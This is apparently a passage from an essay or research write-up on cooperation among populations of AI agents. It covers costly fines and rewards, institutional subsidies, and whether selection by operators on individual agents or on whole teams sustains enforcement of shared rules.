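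When incentives were weak, cooperation collapsed with or without subsidies. The institution added 1 to a subsidised player's payoff in every interaction, which more than covered the 0.6 that each fine or reward cost. A subsidy can stop plain cooperators from outcompeting punishers, but it can't make weak fines deter defectors.

Enforcement of a rule could also weaken even if the rule stayed in every agent's prompt. In the token market, accuracy fell only because it required more writing. If operators similarly selected agents for low token use, the agents might put less effort into checking who had contributed.

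Selection can also favour costly incentives if it acts on whole teams. With the values from the coding example, a team of combined players earns 1.95 per member in each group, while a team of punishers earns 1.50. A customer who chose between the two teams by total output would pick the combined players, who reward each other. If rewards were plain transfers, both teams would earn 1.50.

*Internal vs. External* offers some evidence that it matters whether selection acts on individual agents or on rules for the whole society. An evolutionary search for such rules produced some instructing agents to pay to fine one another, which agents discussing rules among themselves had never proposed. A rule for everyone can survive because it benefits the group, whereas an individual agent can gain by leaving enforcement to others.

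The dispute therefore depends partly on facts that operators could collect, such as how much each agent spends on rewards and fines and how often other operators adopt its prompt or model. If agents that spend less are copied more often than others that do their main tasks equally well, selection is acting against rewards and fines.
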